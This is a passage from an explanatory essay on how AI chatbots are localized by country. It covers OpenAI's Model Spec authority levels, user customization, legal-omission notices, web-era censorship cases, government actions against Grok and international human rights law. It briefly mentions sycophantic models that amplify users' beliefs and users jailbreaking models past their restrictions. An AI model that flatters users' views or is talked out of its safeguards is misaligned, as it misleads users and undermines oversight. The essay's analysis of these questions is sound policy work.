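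Albergotti also reports that OpenAI would keep offering its global ChatGPT in the UAE, changing it only where Emirati law prohibits certain content. If that is right, ordinary residents would not have to use the government's version. But civil servants might use that version to draft letters and public information, so its political line could reach residents who never use it themselves.

Since then, OpenAI's business in the UAE has grown. The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) describes several agreements in November. One project turns government regulations into a form that software can apply, so that AI can help officials check permit applications. It uses OpenAI's GPT models, running on computers in the UAE, and a pilot already handles food imports. OpenAI also signed a five-year agreement covering government, business and education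 with Inception42, a company that helps organizations adopt AI. The National does not mention a ChatGPT tuned to the country's politics, so it is unclear whether OpenAI finished that version, changed it or dropped it.

Even if the unnamed source is right, the argument from self-government would not support the project. G42's chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of the president, and Emiratis cannot vote the ruling families out, so a political line the monarchy prefers is not evidence of what Emiratis want. OpenAI also has reasons to please this customer. MGX, an investment company backed by G42, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025, and Albergotti notes that the UAE's money might matter again as OpenAI tried to raise another $50 billion.

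The red lines would not clearly forbid such a version. Praising the monarchy whenever a citizen asked about politics might count as large-scale manipulation, but helping officials write in the government's usual style probably would not, and OpenAI would have to decide which cases in between count. The decision would be easier under OpenAI's rule on objectivity, but that rule doesn't apply to a version made for a government.

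### Whether tone can change without substance

Some local changes clearly comply with OpenAI's rule that localization may alter tone but not the substance or balance of facts. A model can use formal address in Korean, return a religious greeting or avoid crude words for sex without changing the information it gives.

The question about the mother is harder. Suppose an Egyptian and a Dutch answer both give accurate information about shared care among the children, paid help at home and residential care. The Egyptian answer starts by calling care for a parent a blessing, explains how brothers and sisters could divide the week, and presents residential care as an option for families with no other choice. The Dutch answer starts with the importance of the daughter's own job and health, and mentions moving in together last. A fact-check would find the answers equally accurate and complete, but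 the Egyptian one implies that she ought to do the caring herself, while the Dutch one implies that she need not.

It is unclear whether OpenAI's line allows that difference. If the order and warmth of an answer count as tone, a local version can recommend almost anything about family life without changing the balance of facts. If they count as substance, little can be localized on this question except the language and the list of services. OpenAI also says in its post that AI should reflect "cultural norms and values", and it is hard to see how a model could reflect Egyptian values about family care without leaning towards family care.

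The line works better for the question about gay rights because there are facts to compare. Suppose a country does not let same-sex couples marry. A model could answer that gay couples cannot marry, or that the law protects marriage as the union of a man and a woman. The second answer makes a restriction sound like a safeguard, but a woman who reads either one learns that she can't marry her girlfriend. The problem arises when a model treats a more reserved tone as a reason to leave things out. It might omit the court case challenging the law, the risk of losing a job and the name of a group that offers legal help, because each seems too forward for a conservative audience. Everything left in the answer would be true, but the user would learn less than she would have in Andorra.

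The way a model answers can also keep a fact from a user, even without any political motive. In ERR's *AI Leap project lead*, an interviewer describes asking the ITI app for the pseudonyms of the Estonian writer Eduard Vilde. The app responded with questions about why he wanted to know and in what context. Visak defended the questions as part of learning but accepted that sometimes the system should simply give the correct answer. If a model responded the same way to a question about gay rights, a frightened user might close the window before getting any information.

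A developer could check for this by having people read both countries' answers in one language, without knowing which country each was for, and list each answer's facts and recommendations. For gay rights, the facts could include what the law permits and punishes, whether the police enforce it and where to get help. If one answer lacked an item, the developer would have to justify the omission. For the mother, the facts might match while the recommendations differed, and the developer would then have to say openly whether a local version may recommend different things. OpenAI's localization post describes no such test.

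## The case for user choice within fixed limits

With a country-specific default, a model gives a daughter in Cairo different advice than it gives a daughter in Utrecht because of where they live. Instead, the developer could let each daughter say what kind of advice she wants. This approach, called bounded customization, lets every user adjust the model within limits that no user can remove.

One reason to let users choose is that people in the same country disagree. In Singapore, for example, no one view of homosexuality has a majority, so no single setting suits the country. Even where nearly everyone agrees, as Egyptians do on the duty to care for their parents, a model can't infer from that which of four siblings should provide the care, or whether a particular daughter can stand living with her mother. The daughter has this information, which her government lacks. She can also change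 the setting if she changes her mind, without waiting for the next survey.

User choice also suits people with ties to more than one country. A nurse from Manila who works in Dubai can ask the model to apply Philippine customs when she writes about her mother and Emirati law when she writes about herself, a combination no national default would provide.

### From a blog post to a research programme

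OpenAI proposed a version of user choice within fixed limits less than three months after it launched ChatGPT, when users were complaining that the answers were politically biased or offensive. Its post *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) said that each user should be able to customize the model "up to limits defined by society". OpenAI accepted that ChatGPT would then give some answers that other people, including its own staff, strongly disagreed with. It also wanted the public to influence the defaults and the limits. It said that making all these decisions alone, or building one monolithic system, would break a promise in its charter to avoid concentrating power. The post does not discuss national versions.

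Kirk, Vidgen, Röttger and colleagues (2023) proposed a three-tier system in *Personalisation within Bounds*. National or international rules would forbid some outputs, the model's provider would add its own restrictions, and users would tailor the model within those limits. They expected personalization to make models more useful and give people more control over them, but warned that it could reduce privacy and increase political polarization.

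*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore, Fisher and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways a model can serve people who disagree. An "Overton pluralistic" model lays out the range of reasonable answers, so the daughter would read the case for both home care and residential care. A "steerably pluralistic" model answers from a particular perspective when someone asks for it. A "distributionally pluralistic" model gives different answers as often as a chosen population would give them. This is useful for simulating a survey but odd as advice, since the daughter would get the minority's answer only by luck. Bounded customization mostly needs steerability, but it also needs a default for people who haven't chosen a perspective. Laying out the range of reasonable answers is one candidate.

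By 2025 OpenAI had built some of this into ChatGPT. *The power of personalized AI* (2025) describes settings where users list the traits they want ChatGPT to have, how it should talk to them and rules it should follow. It gives the example of someone caring for an elderly relative, who might want a supportive tone. Hardly anybody would object to that, but users can also use the same box to ask ChatGPT to answer as a conservative Muslim or a secular feminist would.

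### Five levels of authority

A model that takes instructions from several people needs rules for which instructions to follow when they conflict. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave every rule and instruction one of five levels of authority, and higher levels override lower ones.

| Level | Who writes the instructions | What can set them aside |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, only in the Model Spec and its detailed policies | Nothing in a conversation |
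| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in system messages | Root rules; system messages can also change the Model Spec's system-level rules |
| Developer | Businesses that build on the models, plus some defaults in the Model Spec | Anything higher; developers can explicitly replace the defaults |
| User | The people using the product, plus defaults such as objectivity | Anything higher; users and developers can explicitly replace the defaults |
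| Guideline | OpenAI, in the Model Spec, mostly on style | Any instruction, or merely a hint from the context |

The user and guideline levels contain most of what a user can customize. A hint from the user can be enough to set aside a guideline. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate, and this sets aside the guideline against swearing even though the user never mentioned swearing.

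Suppose the daughter saves an instruction to keep answers short and to advise her from a Muslim perspective. Her request for short answers replaces a guideline, and her request for a Muslim perspective can replace the default of objectivity because she made it explicitly. If she later asks for a long comparison of care homes, the model follows the later instruction, because both come from her. If she asks for help tricking her mother into signing away her flat, the model refuses, because users' settings cannot change that limit.

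As thezvi notes, OpenAI moved one rule from root to user level in its October 2026 revision. Under that rule, a model should control the side effects of its actions.

Businesses outrank users in this scheme. If the daughter uses an insurer's app and the insurer has told the model to discuss family care before paid care, the model will do so even if her own setting differs. OpenAI allows this because it trusts that businesses with overly restrictive rules will be less competitive in an open market. That is plausible for a recipe app, but much less so for a ministry's website or an app that a school assigns, because the user can't switch to a competitor. The scheme therefore offers the most choice to people who use ChatGPT directly and the least to people whose government has chosen the product for them.

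### When country defaults beat user settings

A small example shows what user choice must achieve to do better than country-specific defaults. Suppose a scale from 1 to 10 measures how strongly an answer leans towards family care. Countries A and B have the same number of users. In A, half the users want an answer at 2 and half want one at 6. In B, half want 6 and half want 10. The squared mismatch is the square of the distance between the answer a user wants and the one she gets, so a miss of 4 points counts as 16 and a miss of 2 points as 4.

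| Arrangement | A, wants 2 | A, wants 6 | B, wants 6 | B, wants 10 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One default at 6 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 | 8 |
| Country defaults at 4 and 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Every user sets her own | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half of each group set their own, the rest keep 6 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Half of each group set their own, the rest keep the country default | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

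Under a single global default, the mean mismatch is 8. Half of that comes from disagreement within each country, and half from the difference between the two countries' averages, which is the only part country defaults can remove. User settings can remove all of the mismatch, but only for people who use them. If a share *s* of each group sets its own answer and the rest keep the global default, the mean mismatch is 8(1 − *s*). Country defaults leave a mean mismatch of 4, so with these numbers user choice does better only if more than half of users change their settings.

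That threshold is less demanding than it sounds, because users who want 6 already have it and lose nothing by leaving the settings alone. Only users who want 2 or 10 need to make a change, and half of that group is a quarter of all users.

The result also depends on squaring the distances. If a miss of 4 points is only twice as bad as a miss of 2, the global default and the country defaults do equally well, with an average miss of 2 points, and user choice does better than both if anyone with a poor fit changes a setting. If only exact matches count, the global default beats the country defaults, because it gives half of all users exactly what they want and the country defaults match nobody exactly. Squaring seems reasonable for the question about the mother, where the daughter can easily ignore a slight slant but might act on a badly wrong answer. Still, anyone who cites the figures of 8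 and 4 in favour of country defaults should have to defend squaring.

Real countries differ in how much their people disagree. In Jordan, opinion about homosexuality is close to uniform, so a national setting would conflict with fewer people's views there than in the example. It would conflict with the views of many people in Singapore, where opinion is more divided.

The last row of the table shows the lowest figure the example reaches unless everybody takes part. Country defaults and user settings can be combined, and on this measure a developer would do best to offer both, whatever share of users changes a setting. The calculation doesn't include the disadvantages of the combination for people who opt out.

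### How many people change a default

In most software, few people change their settings. Jared Spool, a usability researcher, collected the Microsoft Word settings of several hundred people and reported in *Do Users Change Their Settings?* (2011) that fewer than 5% had changed anything. His survey was informal and covered only one program. If 5% of each group in the example changed their settings, the mean mismatch would fall only from 8 to 7.6.

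Until August 2025, ChatGPT users who wanted a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, generally had to select it themselves. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that fewer than 1% of free users and 7% of Plus subscribers had been using one on any given day. After OpenAI released GPT-5, which could switch to reasoning automatically, the figures rose to 7% and 24%. Some subscribers may have tried the slower models and preferred the fast ones, and a menu of model names is very different from a question about family or religion. Even so, most subscribers did not use a prominent menu on most days, although they were paying for the product.

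OpenAI's post on personalization gives no figure for how many people fill in the settings it describes. Such a figure would also leave out the customizing that users do in the conversation itself. A daughter who types "she can't move in with me" about her mother has corrected the default without opening a menu. People probably do this constantly when the default gets their circumstances wrong. They are much less likely to do it when an answer leans slightly towards one view of the family, because they may not notice.

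People do express preferences when asked directly. Johnson and Goldstein (2003), in *Do Defaults Save Lives?*, asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When the default was not to donate, 42% agreed to donate. When the default was to donate, 82% stayed donors, and when people had to choose without a default, 79% chose to donate. A developer could likewise ask new users a few questions instead of waiting for them to find the settings. That would raise the share who choose, but many would click through the questions to get to the product, and some have good reason to avoid creating a record of honest answers about religion or sex.

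A model could also infer preferences from earlier conversations, which requires no effort from the user. OpenAI's revised rules permit this for practical matters. Infobae describes an example in which a model comparing job offers may remember that the user values predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets her correct it. OpenAI doesn't extend this to contested questions, even though people disagree most about these, so users get the default unless they ask for something else.

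Telling a model where they come from is a poor substitute for users stating their preferences. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) found in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* that telling GPT-5.4 the user's country moved its answers only 0.007 closer to that country's survey responses, on a scale from 0 to 1.

None of this evidence measures how many people would change a setting about values, but it suggests that the share is unlikely to exceed one half without some prompting. In the example, country defaults would therefore usually leave less squared mismatch than one global default with optional settings.

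### Echo chambers

People who can choose a model's perspective may choose the one that agrees with them. OpenAI warned in its 2023 post that extreme customization could produce "sycophantic AIs that mindlessly amplify people's existing beliefs". Some experimental evidence supports this worry. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, had people research contested topics with either a conventional search engine or a conversational one built on a language model. Those who used the conversational one asked more one-sided questions, and a version that agreed with their opinions made this worse.

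Defenders of user choice can reply that a country-specific default has the same fault on a larger scale, because it gives a whole population the majority's view when nobody asked for it. A user who writes "answer as a socialist would" at least knows that she chose that view. She may have forgotten the setting two years later, so the model should mention it when it has changed an answer that matters, much as the model states its assumption about predictable hours.

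Users can also choose settings that counter their own bias, such as an instruction always to include the best argument against their view. In a similar example from the October 2026 Model Spec, a user tells ChatGPT to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse. Clubic reports that if she then asks for a chocolate cake, the model asks whether she means it and places the order if she confirms. thezvi would like users to be able to bind themselves more firmly. For political reading, a reminder that the user can override is probably about right, because she can still get a one-sided answer but has to choose it deliberately.

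User choice is harder to justify when it extends to facts. OpenAI also lets users explicitly ask for "a different factual stance", which makes sense for fiction or for rehearsing a debate. But a father who has told his model to treat homosexuality as a curable illness may pass on its answer to a son who never saw the instruction. A developer could set stricter limits than OpenAI does by letting users choose an answer's perspective and emphasis but not its medical and legal facts, except in fiction or debate that the model labels as such.

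### What a profile can reveal

If a woman in Amman saves the instruction "I'm a lesbian, so don't leave anything out", that one line reveals what the police would otherwise have to piece together from months of conversations. They might get it by demanding it from the company or making her unlock her phone. A family member who borrows the phone might also find it.

OpenAI's newer rules on context govern what ChatGPT writes to other people, but they don't limit what a court can order the company to hand over. In one example that Clubic describes, ChatGPT writes a birthday invitation for a friend who has recently stopped drinking and suggests ramen and mini-golf without mentioning his sobriety.

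Part of the risk exists without any profile, since her question about gay rights is already in her chat history. Developers can reduce the rest by keeping settings on the user's own device, letting them expire, or wording them so that they reveal little. For example, "Give full detail on legal questions" reveals little because a landlord could choose it too. Better still, the model can give everyone that detail by default, so that nobody has to identify herself to get it. People need a good default for preferences that are dangerous to state, while user choice works well for safer ones, such as wanting religious guidance in a religious country.

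This weakens the case for combining country defaults with user settings. If the Jordanian default is reserved about homosexuality, the records of who switched it off form a short list of people, which a government might want to see. A single complete default for everyone creates no such list. The two-country example assumed that changing a setting has no drawbacks for the user, but for some users having to change it is the system's greatest drawback.

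### Who sets the limits

If users can customize a model within fixed limits, the main argument is no longer about what the defaults should be but about what the limits should be. In 2023, OpenAI wrote of limits that society would define, but its 2025 post on personalization refers to "broad, common-sense boundaries" in the company's usage policies. According to Infobae, OpenAI writes the revised Model Spec and sets the limits, businesses direct their applications within those limits, and users steer the model within what both allow.

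OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in democratic ways of deciding what rules AI systems should follow. OpenAI also says it changed some parts of the Model Spec that respondents to its 2025 public survey disagreed with. In both cases the company chose the questions and decided what to do with the answers. Limits could instead come from international human rights law, which no company wrote.

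Supporters of user choice can fairly say that limits need less agreement than defaults do. Egyptians and the Dutch disagree about who should look after an ageing mother, but very few people in either country want a model to help someone rob her. A short list of prohibitions also gives the people who write it less influence over ordinary answers than a worldwide default does. But the list has to cover more than crime, because a setting often affects people other than the person who chose it. The ageing mother has no say in how her daughter configures the model, and neither does a 19-year-old whose father asks for advice about him from the strictest perspective on offer. This is no reason to forbid such settings, since books and clergy have always given people one-sided advice about their relatives. It is a reason to keep some parts of an answer under every setting, such as a warning that a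 course of action could put the son in danger.

National law complicates the limits further. Kirk and colleagues put it in the outermost tier, above the company and the user, and thezvi observes that OpenAI's revised explanation of what root-level rules are for puts more emphasis on "violating applicable laws". A law against fraud deprives few users of a choice they ought to have. But a Ugandan who asks for a complete and sympathetic account of gay rights may be asking for something her parliament has made it a crime to promote, and if the law ranks above her settings, she can't choose to receive it.

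## The case for following local law

A company that gives the Ugandan user a full answer may be breaking the law. Supporters of deference to local law (changing or withholding an answer because the law where the user is requires it) also argue that courts can review a law and parliaments can repeal it, whereas Ugandans have no such remedy against a rule that a company in San Francisco writes for itself. In 2014 Uganda's Constitutional Court annulled an earlier act against homosexuality because parliament had passed it without a quorum. In 2024 the court struck down parts of the current act but kept most of it, including most of the ban on promotion. Supporters can make the argument for deference without approving of the 2024 ruling.

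A company that picks which laws to obey puts its own judgment, or its home country's, above the judgment of the people it serves. Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany but not in the United States, so an American company that ignored the German law would be setting the limits of speech for Germans. Many laws also protect people outside the conversation. In England, a woman who reports a rape has a right to lifelong anonymity, and a chatbot that named her would harm her even if the user found the answer useful.

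Regulators have won improvements for users too. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country. About four weeks later, OpenAI restored the service with clearer privacy information, an age check and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data in training.

The other main argument for following local law is that it keeps AI models available. OpenAI justifies compliance by its aim of serving all of humanity, and a company that defies a government may have its product blocked or its local staff arrested. If ChatGPT were blocked in Egypt, a woman in Cairo who uses it for help with her mother's medicines would lose that help along with whatever the government objected to. Albergotti points out that OpenAI and Anthropic can do plenty of business with people who want to be more productive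 and don't ask politically sensitive questions.

Defying a local law sometimes works, but users can lose access in the meantime. Turkey blocked Wikipedia in April 2017 over articles that linked the Turkish state to jihadist groups in Syria. Wikipedia kept the articles, and Turks went without the site for almost three years. Access returned in January 2020 only because the Constitutional Court was willing to rule against the government, finding that the block violated freedom of expression. Where courts won't do that and voters can't remove the government, people can challenge a law only in theory, and the main reasons to obey it are to keep the service available and staff safe. Deferring to local law also doesn't distinguish the German law from the Ugandan one. The three-part test in international human rights law is meant to do that.

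### Orders, vague laws and wishes

The case for following local law is strongest when a court or regulator orders a company to withhold something specific. The company can then check which law the order relies on, appeal the order, and withhold only what it covers.

A vague law, such as the Russian or Ugandan ban, gives much less guidance. A company that has to guess what prosecutors will object to will tend to withhold too much, because they can punish it for answering and hardly anyone will punish it for not answering. The company could instead withhold only content that the law plainly covers, such as child abuse images, and wait for an order before withholding anything else. That is risky in a country that arrests people before it issues orders, and impossible where a regulator has to approve a chatbot before its launch.

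Sometimes a government wants something that no law requires. The UAE, for example, reportedly hoped that a version of ChatGPT for its officials would take a particular political line. The arguments for following local law don't apply in such cases, because there is no statute to read or ruling to appeal. A company may still agree for commercial reasons, but it shouldn't describe the result as legal compliance.

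A government request can work almost as well as an order. Info.sk's *Obavy o bezpečnosť. Po firme Anthropic musela prístup k novým modelom obmedziť* describes two American examples from June 2026, both about who could use a model rather than what it could tell them. The US government ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to keep all foreigners from using its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. This was so complicated that Anthropic suspended access for everybody. The government only asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 models, but OpenAI still restricted them to a small group of trusted partners, while objecting that such a process should not become the long-term norm. OpenAI began offering one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, to paying ChatGPT users on July 9.

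### OpenAI's exception for legal compliance

The October 2025 Model Spec does not let localization override objectivity or other principles above the guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". This exception lets a local version of ordinary ChatGPT leave out a relevant fact or one side of a dispute when national law requires it, which the rule would otherwise forbid.

The exception in the Model Spec is a better guide to what OpenAI will do than the company's post of February 2026, which sounds firmer. In the post, OpenAI promises that localization "will not override the binding rules throughout the Model Spec" and names objectivity as one of those rules, with no exception. Taken alone, that sentence implies that no government could get a fact removed from ChatGPT. But in the next item of the same list, OpenAI promises notices for content omitted due to legal requirements,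 so it evidently expected to omit some.

The exception for local law probably still stands. None of the changes to the Model Spec that OpenAI listed between September 2025 and August 2026 mentions local law. thezvi compared the revision of October 29, 2026 with the earlier text and found the two similar in philosophy and practice, which suggests but doesn't prove that the exception survived.

The exception has limits. In a separate section of the 2025 text, OpenAI tells its models to follow local law as far as the red lines allow. Where the two conflict, a model should still provide safety-critical information, add context or refuse the request. If a law required a model to help the police identify gay people, the model should refuse, because the red lines rule out persecution and mass surveillance. A model that changes an answer for legal reasons must also avoid undermining users' ability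 to form informed opinions, which is hard to do if it removes a relevant fact.

That section has system-level authority, so OpenAI can switch it off, but a ministry or business that builds on the model can't. It also seems to apply to every local deployment, which would make it broader than the promises OpenAI makes only for consumer products. But it requires the model to notify users only when the law makes it leave something out. If a ministry instructs its own chatbot not to discuss gay rights, no law has required the omission, so the section doesn't require a notice.

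### What a legal-omission notice tells the user

When a model leaves out information for legal reasons, a notice gives the type of information missing and the reason. The 2025 rules forbid the notice from revealing the information itself and require the model to identify anything it added for legal reasons. OpenAI separately committed to further transparency when it significantly adapts its models to local laws, especially where this could affect fundamental human rights.

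Suppose a country punishes sex between men, and a regulator has ordered chatbots not to name groups that support gay people. If a user there asks what rights gay people have, a reply that followed the rules might read:

> Sex between men is a crime here and can lead to prison. Same-sex couples cannot marry or adopt, and no law stops an employer from dismissing someone for being gay. Police have used messages on people's phones as evidence. If they arrest you, I suggest asking for a lawyer before you answer questions. I have left out the names and contact details of organizations that support gay people because a regulator's order under the law against promoting homosexuality forbids me to give them in this country.

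The notice keeps the user from concluding that no such organization exists, and she can ask a friend abroad to find one. She would have learned almost nothing from "Some information is unavailable." Albergotti describes a message that is worse in another way. If a country banned the promotion of LGBTQ+ content, he writes, users who asked about gay rights might be told that the request violates the law there. This suggests that asking was illegal, which could frighten users out of asking again. If the message replaced the whole answer, they would also lose the parts that the ban doesn't cover.

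Precise notices are riskier for the company, because a regulator might treat even the phrase "organizations that support gay people" as promotion. Some governments also keep their orders secret. India's 2009 rules on blocking online content, for example, require confidentiality about requests and the action taken on them. A company under such a rule may not be able to give the user a reason, and would then have to challenge the rule, refuse the whole topic or break its promise.

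### What web companies did

Web companies tried most of these methods before chatbots existed. In 2000 two French groups that campaign against racism and antisemitism sued Yahoo because people in France could view Nazi memorabilia on its auction site. French criminal law forbids displaying such objects. A Paris court ordered Yahoo to keep French users away from the auctions, and Yahoo replied that it couldn't tell who was French. The court's experts estimated that it could identify about 70% of French users from their network addresses, and nearly 90% if it also asked users to declare their nationality. The court set a penalty of 100,000 francs for each day of delay. In January 2001 Yahoo banned most such items worldwide, while denying that the ruling was the reason. It also challenged the order in American courts, which dismissed its case in 2006.

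In January 2012 Twitter announced that it would withhold a post only in the country whose law required it, show users there a notice in its place, and send the legal requests it received to a public database. It first used the system that October, when German police asked it to block the account of a banned neo-Nazi group. The legal-omission notice closely resembles Twitter's notice, but Twitter's system was easier to check because anyone outside Germany could read the withheld posts and judge the request. When a chatbot leaves out a sentence, there may be no full version to compare with its answer.

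Google's Chinese search engine, launched in 2006, told users when it had removed results under local law. Google stopped censoring it in 2010. In August 2018 the news site The Intercept revealed that Google was developing Dragonfly, a censored search app for China that would block searches for terms such as "human rights" and "student protest". No law obliged Google to return to China, but returning would have required it to accept censorship. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that internal tests showed the app could serve well over 99% of queries. That is a strong argument that a censored service can still give people access to information, but the remaining queries presumably included those the government most wanted to stop. After protests from employees and human rights groups, a Google executive told US senators in July 2019 that the company had terminated the project.

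*Google v CNIL* partly settled how far one country's rules can reach. CNIL, the French data protection authority, had fined Google €100,000 because, when people won the removal of links about themselves under the EU's "right to be forgotten", Google removed the links only from the European versions of its search engine. In September 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law required removal throughout the EU but not worldwide, though national authorities could still order wider removal in particular cases. A chatbot developer can use a filter or a system prompt to comply with a country's law only in that country. Post-training its shared model to satisfy one government would change the answers everywhere, much as Yahoo's ban changed the auctions for Americans.

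### Laws and orders aimed at chatbots

Governments have since made similar demands of companies that run chatbots, including xAI, whose chatbot Grok also replies publicly to posts on X.

| Case | Law | Demand | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2023 | Interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023 | Uphold "core socialist values"; services that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China |
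| India, February 2024 | Information technology rules of 2021 and criminal law, according to a minister | The minister complained about Gemini's answer on whether Narendra Modi is a fascist | Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem |
| Turkey, July 2025 | Internet law and bans on insulting the president and the memory of Atatürk | A court ordered the blocking of about 50 posts by Grok | xAI said it was removing inappropriate posts |
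| Indonesia, January 2026 | A 2020 regulation that makes online services responsible for prohibited content | The government blocked Grok over fake sexual images | xAI said it was disabling sexualized images of real people |
| Malaysia, January 2026 | Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 | The regulator demanded safeguards, then restricted access to Grok | X first relied on user reports; xAI then announced the same change |

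China's measures are the only rules in the table written specifically for generative AI. A 2024 technical standard gives companies targets for complying with the measures. In tests, a model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it is supposed to refuse and no more than 5% of those it is supposed to answer.

Gemini had written that some experts characterized Modi's policies as fascist, and users noticed that it was more guarded about Donald Trump. India's complaint about the answer was not an order, and no court decided whether the answer was illegal. A week later the ministry advised companies to get its permission before offering unreliable or under-tested models in India, but it dropped that requirement within two weeks. In March Google also restricted Gemini's answers about the Indian election. It had announced a similar restriction for American elections before the complaint, so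 the complaint may not have been the cause.

The Philippines blocked Grok's website in January 2026, within a week of Indonesia and Malaysia acting against Grok. Bloomberg's *Philippines Bans Grok Website, Eyes X Talks as Backlash Grows* (2026) reports that the head of the country's cybercrime centre wanted xAI to remove Grok's ability to generate pornography, especially child pornography. The block did not cover Grok on X, which the official admitted was a challenge because the government can only block websites. xAI replied "Legacy Media Lies" when Bloomberg asked for comment.

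All three governments had restored access by early February, after receiving assurances about safeguards. Their demands were easier to meet than a ban on promoting homosexuality would be, because a company can block a type of image for everybody without affecting answers about the law. These demands also show why a company should follow local law, since the people pictured had not agreed to the images.

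### Why a model is harder to restrict than a web page

The Turkish court could identify 50 posts because each had its own address. A chatbot's private answer has no address, and the model may write a different answer the next time. Albergotti notes that this unpredictability makes compliance a new technical problem, and that users can "jailbreak" a model, or get it to ignore its restrictions. A chatbot that complied 99.9% of the time would still break the rule a thousand times in every million relevant answers.

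A company can reduce that number by blocking more, but it will also block harmless answers. A filter that removed every mention of homosexuality would stop a doctor from asking about a patient's HIV risk and a father from asking how to talk to his son. A narrower filter would miss the same information in a translation or a short story. The notice can also be missing if the model has to write it. A separate program that removes text can add the notice more reliably, but it can't explain anything the model had already left out.

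Users can also switch to models that no company controls. Albergotti expects governments to have particular trouble with open-source models small enough to run on a phone, which dissidents could adapt and share. A strict law might therefore push the people it targets from a restricted ChatGPT to a less capable but unrestricted model.

Leaving out one fact can also make the rest of an answer misleading. Russia decriminalized sex between men in 1993, but in November 2023 its Supreme Court banned what it called the international LGBT movement as extremist, and people have since faced penalties for displaying rainbow symbols. If an order made a chatbot omit everything about that ruling, the chatbot could still truthfully tell a user that sex between men is legal, and she might then post a rainbow flag and be arrested. A search engine that removes one page still leaves others that could warn her,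 but a chatbot combines its sources into one answer that looks complete.

A notice at the end might not be enough to protect her. The model could mention that there are other restrictions it cannot describe right where it says that sex between men is legal, or it could decline to summarize the law at all. Under OpenAI's 2025 rules, the warning about the flag arguably counts as safety-critical information, which the model should give even if the law forbids it. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in Russia, but in any country with such an order, the company would have to break the law, break its own rule or leave.

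## International human rights law as a minimum everywhere

A company needs a standard that neither government wrote by itself if it wants to treat Germany's ban on Holocaust denial differently from Uganda's ban on promoting homosexuality. Supporters of a human-rights minimum take that standard from international human rights law and would require every local version of a model to meet it. The minimum rules out some answers and omissions and leaves the rest open, so a developer can combine it with one global default, country-specific defaults or user settings.

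International human rights law goes back to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. The Declaration is not a treaty, so governments later put most of its contents into binding treaties. The most important for chatbots is the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966), in force since 1976. Article 19 of the Covenant protects the right to hold opinions without interference and to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". These rights belong to the user, not the chatbot, so a government that makes a chatbot withhold information from a woman in Kampala restricts her right to receive it.

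The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of 18 independent experts, monitors compliance with the Covenant. Its *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains how the committee interprets Article 19. Courts and governments give weight to this interpretation, but it does not bind them.

The Covenant binds states, not companies. The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) state that every business should avoid infringing human rights wherever it operates, even where the government fails to protect them. The principles create no new legal obligations. They count omissions among a company's activities, so an AI company can fall short of them if its model leaves something out of an answer.

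### When national law conflicts with human rights

Under Principle 23, companies should comply with all applicable laws and respect human rights. Reuters Events points out that a company sometimes cannot do both. In that case, the United Nations expects it to honour human rights principles as far as circumstances allow and to be able to demonstrate its efforts.

When a national law conflicts with human rights, BIICL, a legal research institute in London, recommends that companies read the law narrowly and take part when regulators consult on their rules. In Uganda, a company might read "promotion" as covering a campaign advertisement but not a summary of the criminal code. If it still has to withhold something, it can do so only in Uganda and tell users about the omission. It could also leave the country. Under the Guiding Principles, however, a company should consider how ending a business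 relationship would affect people's rights before doing so, and the same reasoning seems to apply to leaving a country.

Principle 23 is therefore weaker than a strict floor. It lets a company fall below the standard if the law leaves no other way and the company has tried to avoid doing so. It is firmer about gross abuses, which UN guidance generally takes to include torture and prolonged arbitrary detention. Companies should treat the risk of contributing to these as a legal compliance issue everywhere. Helping the police find gay users to arrest would be much harder to excuse than leaving out the name of a support group. A developer that also adopts a strict floor for information goes beyond Principle 23 and has to be willing to leave a country rather than fall below that floor.

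How much a company must do also depends on its part in the harm. If OpenAI removed facts from its own model's answers, it would be causing the harm and should stop. If a ministry built a chatbot on the model and told it to avoid discussing gay rights, OpenAI might be contributing to the harm or only connected to it through a customer. It should then use its leverage, such as the terms of the contract, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. This responsibility also covers versions made for governments, to which OpenAI's consumer promises don't apply.

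### The three-part test

Governments may restrict expression under Article 19, but every restriction has to meet three conditions. One of these, legality, requires a public law that is precise enough for people to tell what it forbids. The UN Human Rights Committee does not accept religious or customary law as a basis for a restriction, or a law that lets officials restrict whatever they like.

The restriction must also have a legitimate aim. The only aims the Covenant allows are protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and public morals.

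Finally, the restriction must be necessary and proportionate. It must achieve its protective aim, use the least intrusive means that would work, and do no more harm than the protection justifies. The government must show "a direct and immediate connection between the expression and the threat". It bears the burden of proof for every condition, and a restriction that fails any of them is unlawful under the Covenant.

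Article 20 requires states to prohibit some speech, including advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that incites discrimination, hostility or violence. A law against incitement still has to pass the Article 19 test.

### A demand to refuse incitement

Suppose a law requires chatbots to refuse to write messages that urge people to attack a religious minority. The law meets the condition of legality if it defines incitement clearly. Its aim is legitimate because it protects the minority's rights and public order, and Article 20 requires a law of this kind.

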